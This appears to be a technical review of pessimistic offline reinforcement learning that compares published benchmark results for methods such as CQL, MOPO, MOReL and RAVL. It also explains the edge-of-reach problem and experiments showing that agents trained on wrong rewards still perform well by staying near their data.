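Most benchmark experiments on pessimistic agents use D4RL, a public collection of datasets released in 2020, and score the trained agent with the task's true reward. Pessimistic agents usually earn more reward on these tests than a policy that copies the data. The scores give much less information about how far the agents move from their data.

### What D4RL contains and what a score can show

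D4RL's most widely used tasks involve three simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a two-legged runner called halfcheetah. Each robot has datasets collected by policies of different skill. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, the random set holds a million steps from an untrained policy, and the expert set a million from a fully trained one. The medium set comes from a policy that performs about a third as well as the expert. The medium-replay set, which some papers call mixed, holds everything an agent recorded while training up to the medium level. The medium-expert set combines medium and expert data.

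A score rescales the agent's total reward $R$ so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100:

$$100\times\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

If a random policy earns 20 and an expert earns 3,220, an agent that earns 1,620 scores 50. An agent that beats the expert scores above 100.

Scores are easiest to interpret next to the score of behavioral cloning, which copies the recorded actions. If cloning scores 35 on a medium dataset and a pessimistic method scores 90, the pessimistic agent must behave differently from the average recorded run. It could be choosing the best recorded action in each state, joining parts of different runs, or moving in ways that the dataset lacks, and all three could give the same score. On expert data, an agent can also score high by staying very close to the data, since copying an expert earns about 100.

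An agent that stayed put by refusing to act would score poorly on these tasks, because a robot that stands still covers no ground.

### The first results for CQL, MOPO and MOReL

Kumar and colleagues compared conservative Q-learning with behavior cloning, with an ordinary online algorithm trained on the fixed data, and with methods that keep the learned policy close to the behavior policy. The results are clearest for the walking robot.

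| Dataset | CQL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 79.2 | 81.3 |
| Expert | 153.9 | 125.7 |
| Medium-replay | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| Medium-expert | 98.7 | 11.3 |
| Random-expert | 91.1 | 2.7 |

CQL's biggest gains came on mixtures of good and bad data. On the random-expert set, copying scored only 0.7, probably because a blend of random and expert movements makes the robot fall. CQL could use the rewards to favor the expert's movements. Its policy may have taken almost only recorded actions, but in very different proportions from the data. On the hopper's medium-expert data, however, copying scored 111.9 and CQL scored 111.0.

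In D4RL's maze tasks, a four-legged robot has to join parts of recorded runs into a route to the goal. CQL scored 61 and 54 on the two medium mazes and about 15 on the two large ones. The other methods scored zero on all four, except for one score of 8. A successful robot could take a route that no recorded run took and still pass only through recorded places.

Kumar and colleagues also trained CQL on small fractions of the data recorded as an agent learned to play Atari games. With 1 percent of the data, CQL scored 14,012 points on Q\*bert, and the best alternative scored 384. With 10 percent, CQL scored 13,856 and the best alternative scored 8,624, but CQL fell behind the best alternative on two of the five games tested. Pessimism therefore helped most when data were scarcest, as the theory of lower bounds would suggest.

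In tests by Yu and colleagues, MOPO, which subtracts model uncertainty from simulated rewards, beat the competing methods on the medium-replay data for all three robots, with scores of 53, 68 and 39. On the walker's medium data it scored 18, while a method that penalizes departures from the behavior policy scored 81. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in the medium data vary too little for a model to generalize well.

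The penalty mattered more on some tasks than on others. On halfcheetah's medium-replay data, the robot earned an average reward of 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it. On the walker's medium-replay data, the average was 1,916 with the penalty and 1,421 without it.

The penalty made a much larger difference on the two tasks that required leaving the data. In one, the four-legged robot had to run at an angle. In the other, Yu and colleagues took recordings of halfcheetah learning to run and changed the rewards to favor jumping. Under the new rewards, the best recorded run earned 1,809, MOPO's policy earned 4,017, and the best method without a world model earned 1,070. Without the penalty, MOPO averaged −981, and its results varied greatly between training runs. On both tasks, MOPO did better when it simulated random actions instead of its own policy's, perhaps because random actions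 reached more of the states that the recordings lacked.

Yu and colleagues also tested MOPO on a simulator of HIV treatment, where the agent chooses doses of two drugs. MOPO earned a reward of 13,485, compared with 15,986 for the best recorded run. An agent that could experiment in the simulator earned 25,716, so MOPO missed much of the available reward.

The original tests of MOReL, which ends a simulated run when its models disagree too much, covered four robots with five datasets each. MOReL had the best score in 12 of the 20 settings and was within the margin of error of the best score in three more. Its agents also far surpassed the policies that produced their data. MOReL earned 3,642 with the hopper and 3,663 with the four-legged robot, using data from policies that earned about 1,000 each. When an untrained policy produced the data, MOReL earned 2,354 with the hopper and only 1,001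 with the four-legged robot.

### How later methods compare

MOReL originally averaged 64 on D4RL, against 55 for CQL and 37 for MOPO, but part of the gap came from the data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) points out that MOReL's results used a later release of D4RL with better-performing data. The difference between releases can be large. An agent trained to copy the walker's medium data scored 6.6 in Kumar and colleagues' comparison and 70.9 in a more recent one.

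That more recent comparison appears in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Sims and colleagues. The table below averages the paper's scores over the three robots. EDAC trains many Q-networks on the recorded data and uses the lowest estimate. MOBILE penalizes disagreement about the value target. RAVL is the method Sims and colleagues propose.

| Method | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All |
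|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2 | 56 | 25 | 63 | 36 |
| CQL | 14 | 63 | 69 | 100 | 62 |
| MOPO | 26 | 73 | 87 | 95 | 70 |
| EDAC | 23 | 87 | 83 | 111 | 76 |
| MOBILE | 30 | 90 | 88 | 112 | 80 |
| RAVL | 28 | 85 | 87 | 109 | 77 |

The best methods come close to expert performance on medium and medium-replay data, where copying does much worse. On random data, the best average is only 30. All five methods that beat copying are pessimistic in some form, so the table alone cannot separate the effect of pessimism from the effects of better models, larger groups of networks and more careful tuning.

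Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. MOPO's original tests on D4RL used simulated runs of at most five steps and penalty weights of at most 5. Lu and colleagues lengthened the runs to 20 steps, measured uncertainty with the standard deviation across the whole group of models, and set the penalty weight automatically. With the same settings on every task, the average score rose from 34 to 49. Searching for the best settings on each task separately raised it to 65.

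For the hopper's medium-expert data, the search selected 43-step runs and a penalty weight of 39, and the score rose from 25 to 106. Longer runs let the simulated agent move farther from the recorded states, but a larger penalty discourages it more from entering states where the model is unreliable. The penalty weight is therefore a poor guide to how close an agent stays to the data.

### Why a perfect model made the agents fail

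The usual explanation for MOPO and similar methods is that the penalty protects the agent from model errors. If so, a better model should improve the agent. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no errors, and keeping the rest of the training procedure unchanged.

With a perfect model, the uncertainty penalties are all zero, so one experiment covers every method of this type. The score fell by more than 80 percent on five of the nine tasks. On medium-expert data, the hopper's score dropped from 113 to 6 and the walker's from 115 to 8. Halfcheetah lost little or nothing on medium and medium-replay data.

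Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short simulated runs. Suppose the plant's log covers reactor temperatures up to 220 degrees, the heater can add at most 10 degrees an hour, and every simulated run starts from a recorded state and lasts five hours. The simulated plant can then reach 270 degrees only at the end of a run. To value the step from 260 to 270, the learner needs an estimate of what 270 degrees is worth. But no simulated step starts at 270, so the learner never corrects that estimate.

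Suppose the plant earns 10 an hour at any temperature, so that with $\gamma = 0.9$ every state has a true value of 100, but the network estimates the value of 270 degrees at 500. The estimated value of heating from 260 becomes 10 + 0.9 × 500 = 460. Working backward in the same way gives 424 for heating from 250 and 336 for heating from 220, a recorded temperature. The agent therefore heats the plant to 270 degrees even though its model of the plant is perfect. A neural network also tends to give neighboring states similar values, so raising the estimate at 260 can raise the one at 270, and the error grows with each round.

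Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it on the last step of a simulated run but no policy can reach it earlier. They checked the explanation in a small environment where the agent moves around a plane. Performance improved at first, but then the agent began to aim for places it had not tried, and it eventually ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Correcting the values of these states alone solved the problem, although it changed the values of only 0.4 percent of the states that came up in training.

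The same mechanism appears to cause most of the trouble on D4RL. When Sims and colleagues trained an agent in a learned model without any penalty, its Q-values exploded. For errors in the predicted rewards to produce values that large, those rewards would have had to be around 100 million, but they stayed below 10.

RAVL drops the penalty on the model's uncertainty. It trains several Q-networks and uses their lowest estimate of the next state's value. Training never corrects the networks at edge-of-reach states, so their estimates tend to differ there, and the lowest is much less likely to be too high. With the perfect model, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine tasks.

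The older penalties probably worked by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be larger far from the data, where the edge-of-reach states also are. Sims and colleagues found that the older penalties correlate with RAVL's. They add that models of the D4RL robots are unusually accurate. In a real plant, a learner might need protection from both kinds of error.

RAVL also keeps the agent near its data, but more loosely than methods without a world model do. EDAC, which learns only from recorded steps, lowers the estimated value of actions that differ from those in the data, while RAVL does this for states that the simulated runs can barely reach. A RAVL controller that avoids those states could still run the reactor at 250 degrees in ways no operator tried, as long as the model predicts the results correctly.

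### Which data and situations the penalty favors

A penalty with the right average strength can still fall on the wrong actions. CQL performs worse when its data are diluted with random steps, so Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to rare clusters of steps. The clustering used no labels, yet for halfcheetah the smaller of two clusters contained about 95 percent of the expert steps and none of the random ones. With the new weights and a looser penalty, performance declined much more slowly for halfcheetah and the walker. The hopper benefited only slightly, and only when 90 percent of the data were random.

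When Zhang and colleagues relaxed the penalty too far, the Q-values grew toward infinity and the agent earned almost nothing. The agent also performed poorly when they relaxed the penalty too little, because it was too conservative.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, studied how pessimism affects an agent that must act in situations it did not see in training. Their main example is a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder sits on a circle, and the hand must reach the center. The agent trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested with it anywhere on the circle. The task is the same from every angle, so a good policy should treat rotated versions of the same situation alike.

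Their theorems concern a network that learns to reproduce given pessimistic Q-values, which must already favor the best action in every training situation. Let $\eta$ be the largest amount by which the pessimistic values fall below the true ones, and let $\delta_Q$ be the smallest gap in value between the best action and the best wrong action.

The first theorem assumes that the pessimistic values are symmetric, meaning that they are the same for rotated versions of a training situation. If $\delta_Q$ is above a threshold, the network will, with high probability, choose the best actions in the new situations too. The threshold does not depend on $\eta$, so the values can be too low by any amount. The second theorem shows that, on some problems, slightly pessimistic values without the symmetry lead to bad choices in new situations, while far more pessimistic values with the symmetry lead to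 the best ones. Both proofs assume infinitely wide networks.

An experiment with ordinary networks gave similar results. The highest possible return was about 1.

| Largest deduction, $\eta$ | Symmetric: training | Symmetric: test | Asymmetric: training | Asymmetric: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
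| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

With symmetric values, the agent generalized almost perfectly even when the deduction was ten times the highest possible return. Larger deductions helped, probably because they widened the gap between right and wrong actions. With asymmetric values, test performance got worse as the deduction grew. In the last row, training performance also collapsed, so poor generalization doesn't fully explain that result. The row for a deduction of 1 is a better test of generalization because both agents performed perfectly in training.

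In offline learning, which actions are penalized depends on the dataset, and datasets are rarely symmetric. If a plant has two identical pumps and the operators nearly always used the left one, a pessimistic method will penalize using the right one. Weltevrede and colleagues gave implicit Q-learning expert data from a single shoulder position, and it scored 0.49 across the circle. Adding rotated copies of the data raised the score to 0.94, and training the policy to give the same output for the original and rotated versions raised it to 0.98. With poor data instead of expert data, the three scores were 0.32, 0.61 and 0.85. This remedy requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and Weltevrede and colleagues tested it on only one simple task.

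### Setting the degree of caution from the data

In *UNIQ*, Upadhyay (2026) tries to set the degree of caution separately for each state. UNIQ builds on implicit Q-learning, which uses the same $\tau$ in every state to set how close the state's value is to that of the best recorded action. UNIQ raises $\tau$ where the data are plentiful and lowers it where they are scarce.

To do this, UNIQ trains several value networks and measures how much they disagree, $\sigma(s)$. The raw disagreement is hard to interpret because its scale differs between tasks. UNIQ therefore sets aside part of the data and checks how far the networks' value for each state is from the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It picks a threshold $\hat q$ that most of these errors fall below, a technique called *split conformal prediction*. The ratio $u = \sigma/\hat q$ then sets the caution:

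$$\tau(s) = \tau_{\min} + (\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(u(s)-1)}}.$$

For example, if $\tau$ ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 and $\beta$ is 4, a state where the disagreement is half the threshold gets a $\tau$ of about 0.86, and one where it is twice the threshold gets about 0.61. The learner's value for the second state is therefore closer to the average value of its recorded actions.

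On nine D4RL tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning, 78.3 for CQL and 92.9 for EDAC, which needs about ten times as much memory. UNIQ also subtracts $\kappa\sigma$ from the value of the next state, and Upadhyay still chooses $\kappa$ by hand for each task. In a test on four tasks with one training run each, a $\kappa$ of 1 scored 77 on the walker's medium data but only 14 on the hopper's medium-replay data. Without the subtraction, the average over the four tasks was 57.7, almost as high as the full method's 59.4.

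The score for the hopper's medium-replay data is also hard to interpret. The main comparison reports an average of 101.6 over three training runs, but the four-task test reports 59.3 for one of those runs. The other two runs would have had to average about 123, higher than any hopper score in the comparison, so the two reported scores probably come from different ways of scoring.

The threshold is calibrated on held-out steps from the same dataset, so it reflects how well the networks fit recorded experience. It cannot guarantee that their disagreement will be large in a state unlike any in the data.

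### How far the agents go from their data

Lu and colleagues measured distance from the data more directly. They trained policies inside learned models without a penalty and kept the policies whose returns the models overestimated most. They then replayed the steps from the learned models in the real simulator to find the models' true error at each step, and measured the distance from each step to the nearest recorded state and action.

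Lu and colleagues measured how often the penalty, the standard deviation across the models, was higher for a bad step than for an ordinary one. It was higher 90 percent of the time when they counted the tenth of steps with the largest model errors as bad, and 79 percent of the time when they counted the tenth farthest from the data as bad. When they counted only the most extreme 1 percent, the figures were 93 percent for errors and 90 percent for distance. The penalty therefore follows the model's errors more closely than it follows distance, and it can be small far from the data. Errors also came in bursts, and a simulated run could return to accurate predictions after a burst.

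These distances come from simulated steps by agents trained without a penalty. To measure how far a pessimistic agent strays from the dataset after deployment, a researcher would have to compare the states it visits and the actions it takes with those in the dataset. D4RL scores don't include these comparisons, so two walkers could both score 90 even if one used only strides from the dataset and the other used a gait that appears nowhere in it.

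The scores also don't measure whether caution makes an agent leave its surroundings alone. The running and hopping robots move across a floor they do not alter. D4RL's kitchen tasks are more informative, because a robot arm earns reward for moving objects such as a kettle and a microwave door to target positions. CQL scored between 44 and 51 on these tasks, and copying scored between 34 and 48. In the recordings, people control the arm to move these objects, so staying near the data here means changing the kitchen. The reward counts only the objects that reach their targets, so an arm that knocked over something else on its way to the kettle could earn the same score.

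## Experiments with wrong rewards: what is left when only caution guides the agent

An agent's D4RL score depends on both its training reward and its caution. To separate the two effects, researchers have trained agents on rewards that contain no information about the task. Any skill these agents show must come from the data and from their tendency to stay near it.

The first results came from work on learning rewards from human feedback. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) replaced the rewards in D4RL datasets with zeros or with their average. On many tasks, the agents did nearly as well as with the true rewards. The paper attributes this to offline methods keeping the agent's actions close to the recorded ones, so an agent with only expert data will act like an expert whatever its reward. This explains the results on expert data, but not how an agent with a meaningless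 reward could outperform the policy that produced its data.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found many such agents. They made three versions of each dataset, replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 datasets from Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Including tuning and repeat runs, they trained about 16,000 agents.

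Two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, train a policy against low value estimates that still fit the data reasonably well. The others are conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning (IQL) and the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer predicts the next action from recent history and a target return, and has no built-in pessimism.

### The hopper that keeps hopping

The hopper's true reward is 1 point for every step it stays upright, plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Negating this reward penalizes every upright step and all forward movement. Since a run ends when the robot falls, an agent that only maximized the negated reward would fall over at once.

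The table shows scores on the hopper's medium data, all measured with the true reward. The recorded runs averaged 44.3, and a policy trained to copy them scored 53.3.

| Method | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| PSPI | 94.5 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |

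ATAC did better with each of the three wrong rewards than with the true one. Its agents stayed upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps allowed, while the recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average. The agents learned to avoid falling although none of these rewards encouraged it, and even when the reward penalized staying upright.

ATAC's hopper moved forward even when trained on the negated reward, which punished forward motion. D4RL gives the hopper a score of 100 for a total reward of about 3,230, so ATAC's 91.5 corresponds to roughly 2,960. Staying upright accounts for about 1,000 of that, and nearly all the rest must come from moving forward. The medium data come from a single policy that hops forward, so an agent has to keep hopping to stay among familiar states for 1,000 steps.

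The result was different with the medium-replay data, which come from an agent in training. With the negated reward, PSPI's hopper again stayed upright for all 1,000 steps, but it scored only 31.0, against 101.4 with the true reward. A score of 31.0 corresponds to a total reward of about 990, which is what a robot would earn by staying upright in place. The more varied data apparently include ways of doing this, and the negated reward made those the better choice.

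ATAC also did much worse on these data, scoring 101.5 with the true reward and 48.1 with the negated one. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent can stay within diverse data in many ways, so the reward determines which one it learns. A broader dataset can therefore make the agent worse if the reward is wrong.

Halfcheetah is a still clearer case because its runs always last 1,000 steps, however the agent moves. On the medium-expert data, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and 41.0 with the negated one, almost the same as the medium policy's 40.7. Trained to earn as little true reward as possible, the agent seems to have picked the slower of the two recorded ways of running and stayed with it.

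The agents were never trained on the true reward, but it helped determine how cautious they were. For every dataset and every relabeling, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of each method except the Decision Transformer, mostly settings that control how pessimistic the method is. They kept the setting that earned the most true reward in the simulator and trained ten new agents with it.

### The key and the lava

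A five-by-five grid world shows how caution can replace a reward. The agent starts in one corner and has 20 steps, each of which can be a move forward or a turn. It earns 1 for reaching a key, loses 1 for touching lava, and loses 0.01 for any other step. Once it reaches the key, it stays there for the rest of the run with no further penalty.

Li and colleagues recorded 500 runs. The agent took the best route to the key in 100 of them and walked into the lava in the other 400. A run ended as soon as the agent touched lava, so only the successful runs lasted all 20 steps.

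A policy that copied the most common choice in each state walked into the lava, because four-fifths of the recorded runs did, and its return was −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration, which works backward from the last step and subtracts a penalty for scarce data, reached the key under the true reward and all three wrong ones, with the best possible return of 0.92.

The method succeeded because it values the end of a run below anything the agent could earn by continuing. It assigns this low value because the data don't include what happens after the agent touches the lava. Li and colleagues set the value at the lowest possible remaining return, minus a penalty of $\beta$ for each remaining step, minus 1. The method also penalizes each recorded step by $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs that include it.

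Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the lava route takes five steps, and the two routes share no steps. With a reward of zero, the lava route has penalties of 5 × 0.005 = 0.025 and then drops to a floor of −(15 × 0.1) − 1 = −2.5, for a total of about −2.5. The data cover every step of the key route, so it has only its penalties of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, for a total of −0.2.

| Reward in the data | Lava route | Key route |
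|---|---|---|
| True | −18.6 | 0.7 |
| Zero | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Random, 0.5 on average | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Negated | −2.5 | −1.1 |

In the last row, touching the lava gives a reward of 1 and reaching the key gives a reward of −1, but the key route still has the higher value because the lava route leads to a point where the recorded data ends.

The recorded runs also had to be cut off in the right places. Suppose the log contained another 100 runs in which the agent wandered safely for all 20 steps. Under the negated reward, wandering would be worth about 0, more than the key route's −1.1, so the agent would never go to the key. Li and colleagues ended any run that had not reached the key after 19 steps. Without the last step, wandering would be worth about −2.1, and the key route would again be worth more.

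### Caution as a constraint

The theorem behind these results applies to any decision problem in which the data cover the best policy. Write $\tilde r$ for the reward in the data, right or wrong, and $\mu(s,a)$ for the share of the data at a state-action pair. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method, given enough data, approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}[\mu(s_t,a_t)=0]\Big] \le 0.$$

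The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the agent takes a step that the data do not cover, so the constraint forbids any such step. The agent maximizes its given reward, but only among policies that stay within the data support for the whole run. The paper calls this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct."

The proof uses the set of all reward functions that agree with $\tilde r$ on the recorded pairs and take any value between $-R$ and 1 on the others. If a method is pessimistic enough, its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under all of these functions at once. One of them is $\tilde r$ minus a large penalty for every unrecorded pair. A policy that does well under that reward must avoid almost all unrecorded pairs, as the constraint requires.

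The theorem requires

$$R = \frac{K}{\delta} + 2,$$

where $\delta$ is the amount of straying to tolerate and $K$ limits how much extra reward a policy could gain by straying. With $K = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the method must guard against a fine of 102 per unrecorded step, when ordinary rewards are at most 1. A weaker penalty may still work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

Li and colleagues show that nine algorithms can be this pessimistic, including ATAC, PSPI and MOReL. MOPO also qualifies if its penalty on unrecorded pairs is about as large as the highest possible return, though the paper only sketches that proof. Penalties tuned for good scores may be smaller. CQL and IQL are not among the nine, which fits their less consistent results. The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy the method is designed to find. The experiments did not include any method with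 a learned world model.

The constraint applies to the long-run results of actions, so following it differs from repeating recorded actions. In the grid world, the copying policy takes only recorded actions until it touches the lava, where the data ends. The pessimistic agent looks ahead and avoids the first step of that route.

### When staying near the data is enough

Staying within the data leads to a good true return only if the policies that stay there perform well under the true reward. Li and colleagues call this property *positive data bias*. The data have a positive bias of $1/\epsilon$ for a set of wrong rewards if, for every reward in the set, any policy that approximately solves the constrained problem has a true return within $\epsilon$ of the best possible one.

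When the data come only from the best policy, an agent can stay within them only by following that policy, and the bias is infinite. This confirms the earlier explanation for expert data. All five algorithms reached expert scores on the walker and halfcheetah expert data under every wrong reward.

When the data come from an expert who occasionally makes bad choices, a copying policy does well because it makes those choices as rarely as the expert did. But the bad choices are in the data, so a pessimistic agent with a wrong reward can make them all the time.

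The hopper and grid world data have a *length bias*, meaning that better runs last longer. People who collect data often create this bias unintentionally, by stopping a robot that is about to damage itself or resetting one that is making no progress. Li, Misra and colleagues explain on the project's web page, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, that the policy that produced the hopper's medium data was unsafe because it fell, but the data were safe because each run ended when the robot was about to fall. Each early stop leaves a gap in the data just after the trouble begins, and a pessimistic agent avoids that gap.

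To estimate the bias of a real dataset, Li and colleagues train a method with each of the three wrong rewards and take the lowest true score. They then divide the best achievable score by the difference between the two scores. If the best score is 100, ATAC's results give 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12, for the hopper's medium data, and 100/(100 − 41.0), or 1.7, for halfcheetah's medium-expert data.

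Data can also be biased against what the user wants. Li and colleagues warn that an agent may then behave badly even with the right reward. They add that offline methods can learn social biases, such as racial or gender bias, from their data, and that relabeling the data with a different reward may not remove them.

Suppose the plant's logging system turns off whenever the operators shut the reactor down. The log then covers only the times when the reactor is running, and the data stops at each shutdown. If the catalyst begins to fail and shutting down would earn more true reward, a strongly pessimistic controller will still keep the reactor running as long as it can do so under recorded conditions.

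### Removing the falls, and removing the unsafe steps

In the experiments with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the final step of every run that ended in a fall. Had they kept those steps, the agent could have fallen and still stayed within the data. The agents trained with wrong rewards therefore differed from those trained on the original data in both their rewards and their data, which lacked those steps.

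To separate the effects, they also trained agents with the true reward after deleting the falls. On the hopper's medium data, the deletion made little difference to ATAC, whose score went from 84.8 to 88.1, or to PSPI, whose score went from 94.5 to 87.2, but CQL's score dropped from 85.0 to 46.3.

CQL scored 81.4 on the walker's original medium data and 2.0 when the reward was set to zero. The wrong reward cannot be the main cause of this drop, because CQL scored 2.1 with the true reward and the falls deleted. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable when the data contain no endings.

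Deleting the falls also gave the agents information about the task. Someone had to decide that falls should be removed, and the edited data then steered the agents away from falling, as a reward penalty might have.

The researchers made similar edits on purpose to 16 SafetyGymnasium datasets, in which simulated vehicles pursue goals and incur a cost for unsafe steps. They deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. They counted an agent as safe if its total cost per run was at most about 34.

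ATAC met this limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialized safety method for each task, trained on the full data, met it on 7. But ATAC earned less reward than the specialized method on 11 tasks, and its costs were about 3 to 6 times the limit on the four tasks that involve driving in circles.

These costs roughly measure how far a trained agent strays from its data after deployment, which D4RL scores do not. The edited data contained no step with a cost, so an agent that incurs one has probably left its data. Even ATAC's lowest cost was around 17 per run, about half the limit. On these tasks, pessimism kept the agents only approximately near their data.

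### The robot arm and later tests

An agent that stays near the Meta-World data has to move objects, as in D4RL's kitchen. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 runs of a hand-written controller and 100 runs of the same controller with random noise added to its actions. They ended a run as soon as the arm completed the task and marked the final state as one the agent could stay in forever. Failed runs stopped after 500 steps.

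With the negated reward, ATAC opened a door in 95 percent of trials, compared with 81 percent for a policy that copied the data. It inserted a peg in 92 percent, compared with 58 percent for copying. Failed runs had higher recorded returns under this reward because every extra step before success earned reward. The agents completed the tasks anyway, since only success led to a state where they could stay indefinitely without leaving the data.

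The results depended on the task and the method. ATAC opened the drawer in 72 percent of trials with the true reward and in 35 percent when all rewards were set to zero. IQL's success rate at inserting the peg fell from 60 percent with the true reward to 11 percent with the negated reward.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on new Meta-World data in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to compare ways of learning a reward from people's preferences, which is impossible on a dataset where zero rewards work as well as the true ones. Most of their data came from the full training history of online agents, up to a success rate of about half.

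IQL did much worse with wrong rewards on these data. When sweeping an object to a target, it succeeded in 98 percent of trials with the true reward and in less than 1 percent with each of the wrong ones. When opening a drawer, it succeeded in 100 percent of trials with the true reward, 26 percent with zeros, 22 percent with random rewards and 0 percent with negated ones. In the earlier study, the corresponding rates on the drawer task were 93, 84, 73 and 52 percent.

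The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues had noted that Meta-World data normally have no positive bias, because successful and failed runs all last 500 steps unless someone ends the successful ones early. Training histories also contain many kinds of behavior, as the hopper's medium-replay data do. Neither study determined which difference mattered more.

Later researchers have generally accepted the finding and changed their tests to account for it. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the data from Choi and colleagues because agents can't learn its tasks from random or constant rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids D4RL as its main benchmark for the same reason. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports the score of an agent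 trained with all rewards set to zero next to the score with the true reward, so readers can see how much the reward contributes on each task.

Rewards of zero can also be useful. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) combined a dataset with known rewards and a larger one without, and gave every step in the larger one a reward of zero. This often worked well without a learned reward model. According to their analysis, the false zeros distort the reward, but the added steps widen the coverage and reduce sampling error.

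### When caution means doing more

The hopper has to act to stay in familiar states because it would otherwise fall over. Industrial plants and machines often need action for the same purpose, since they wear out, clog and drift when left unattended.

Suppose the plant's controller can either wait or carry out upkeep each hour. Waiting earns 1, but each time the plant has a 0.2 probability of drifting into conditions that are not in the log. Upkeep prevents the drift but earns only 0.6, because it uses labor and materials. The log contains many hours of both. As before, $\gamma$ is 0.9.

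A strongly pessimistic controller treats the unrecorded conditions as worth −10, which is what it would get from a reward of −1 per hour forever, as in MOReL's HALT state. Constant upkeep is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The value $W$ of always waiting satisfies

$$W = 1 + 0.9\,\big(0.8\,W + 0.2 \times (-10)\big),$$

which gives $W = -0.8/0.28$, or about −2.9. The pessimist therefore pays for upkeep every hour.

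A controller that is neutral toward uncertainty uses its best guess instead. If it expects the drifted plant to earn 0.9 per hour, the unrecorded conditions are worth 9 and always waiting is worth 2.62/0.28, or about 9.4, so it waits and lets the drift happen.

The pessimist's choice does not depend on having the right reward.

| Reward given to the pessimist | Always upkeep | Always wait |
|---|---|---|
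| True | 6.0 | −2.9 |
| Zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Random, 0.5 on average | 5.0 | −4.6 |
| Negated | −6.0 | −10.0 |

The controller's choice depends on the degree of pessimism. With the true reward, upkeep is the better choice only if the controller estimates the drifted plant's value at less than about 3.8, or 0.38 per hour. If a mild penalty lowered that estimate from 9 to 5, the controller would still wait.

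The choice also depends on which actions the log contains. If the operators never carried out upkeep, a pessimistic controller with a HALT state would value it at 0.6 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.4. Waiting, at −2.9, would then be the more cautious option, so the controller would let the plant drift.

When the log includes upkeep, the pessimistic agent stays near its data by keeping the plant in recorded conditions and repeating a recorded action. But it also intervenes every hour, while the neutral controller does nothing. If upkeep means flushing the pipes with groundwater, the pessimistic agent keeps the reactor as it was but drains the aquifer faster.

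## Agents that test the unfamiliar: comparisons with Bayesian and adaptive learners

The pessimistic controller in the upkeep example pays for upkeep every hour, so it never collects data on what the drifted plant would earn. It values the unrecorded conditions at −10 on its first day and would still do so ten years later. Training sets the penalty for each state and action, and the deployed policy is a fixed rule that picks an action from the current readings. Even if a storm pushed the plant into the drifted conditions and they proved profitable, the rule would not change.

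An ordinary pessimistic learner therefore plans as if the uncertainty penalty applies every time it takes an unfamiliar action. If the predicted gain is larger than the penalty, it takes the action anyway. Otherwise it avoids the action, because trying it once would not reduce the penalty on later attempts. An agent that keeps learning after deployment can instead try the action once and use the result in later decisions.

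### What one trial is worth

Suppose again that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that a familiar way of running the plant earns 1 per step, for a return of 10. An unknown option earns either 1.5 or 0.5 per step, and a single step is enough to find out which. If the agent tries the option, finds that it earns 0.5 and goes back, its return is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5.

| Plan | Option earns 1.5 | Option earns 0.5 | Worst case | Average at even odds |
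|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Switch for good | 15 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Try once, keep the better | 15 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 12.25 |

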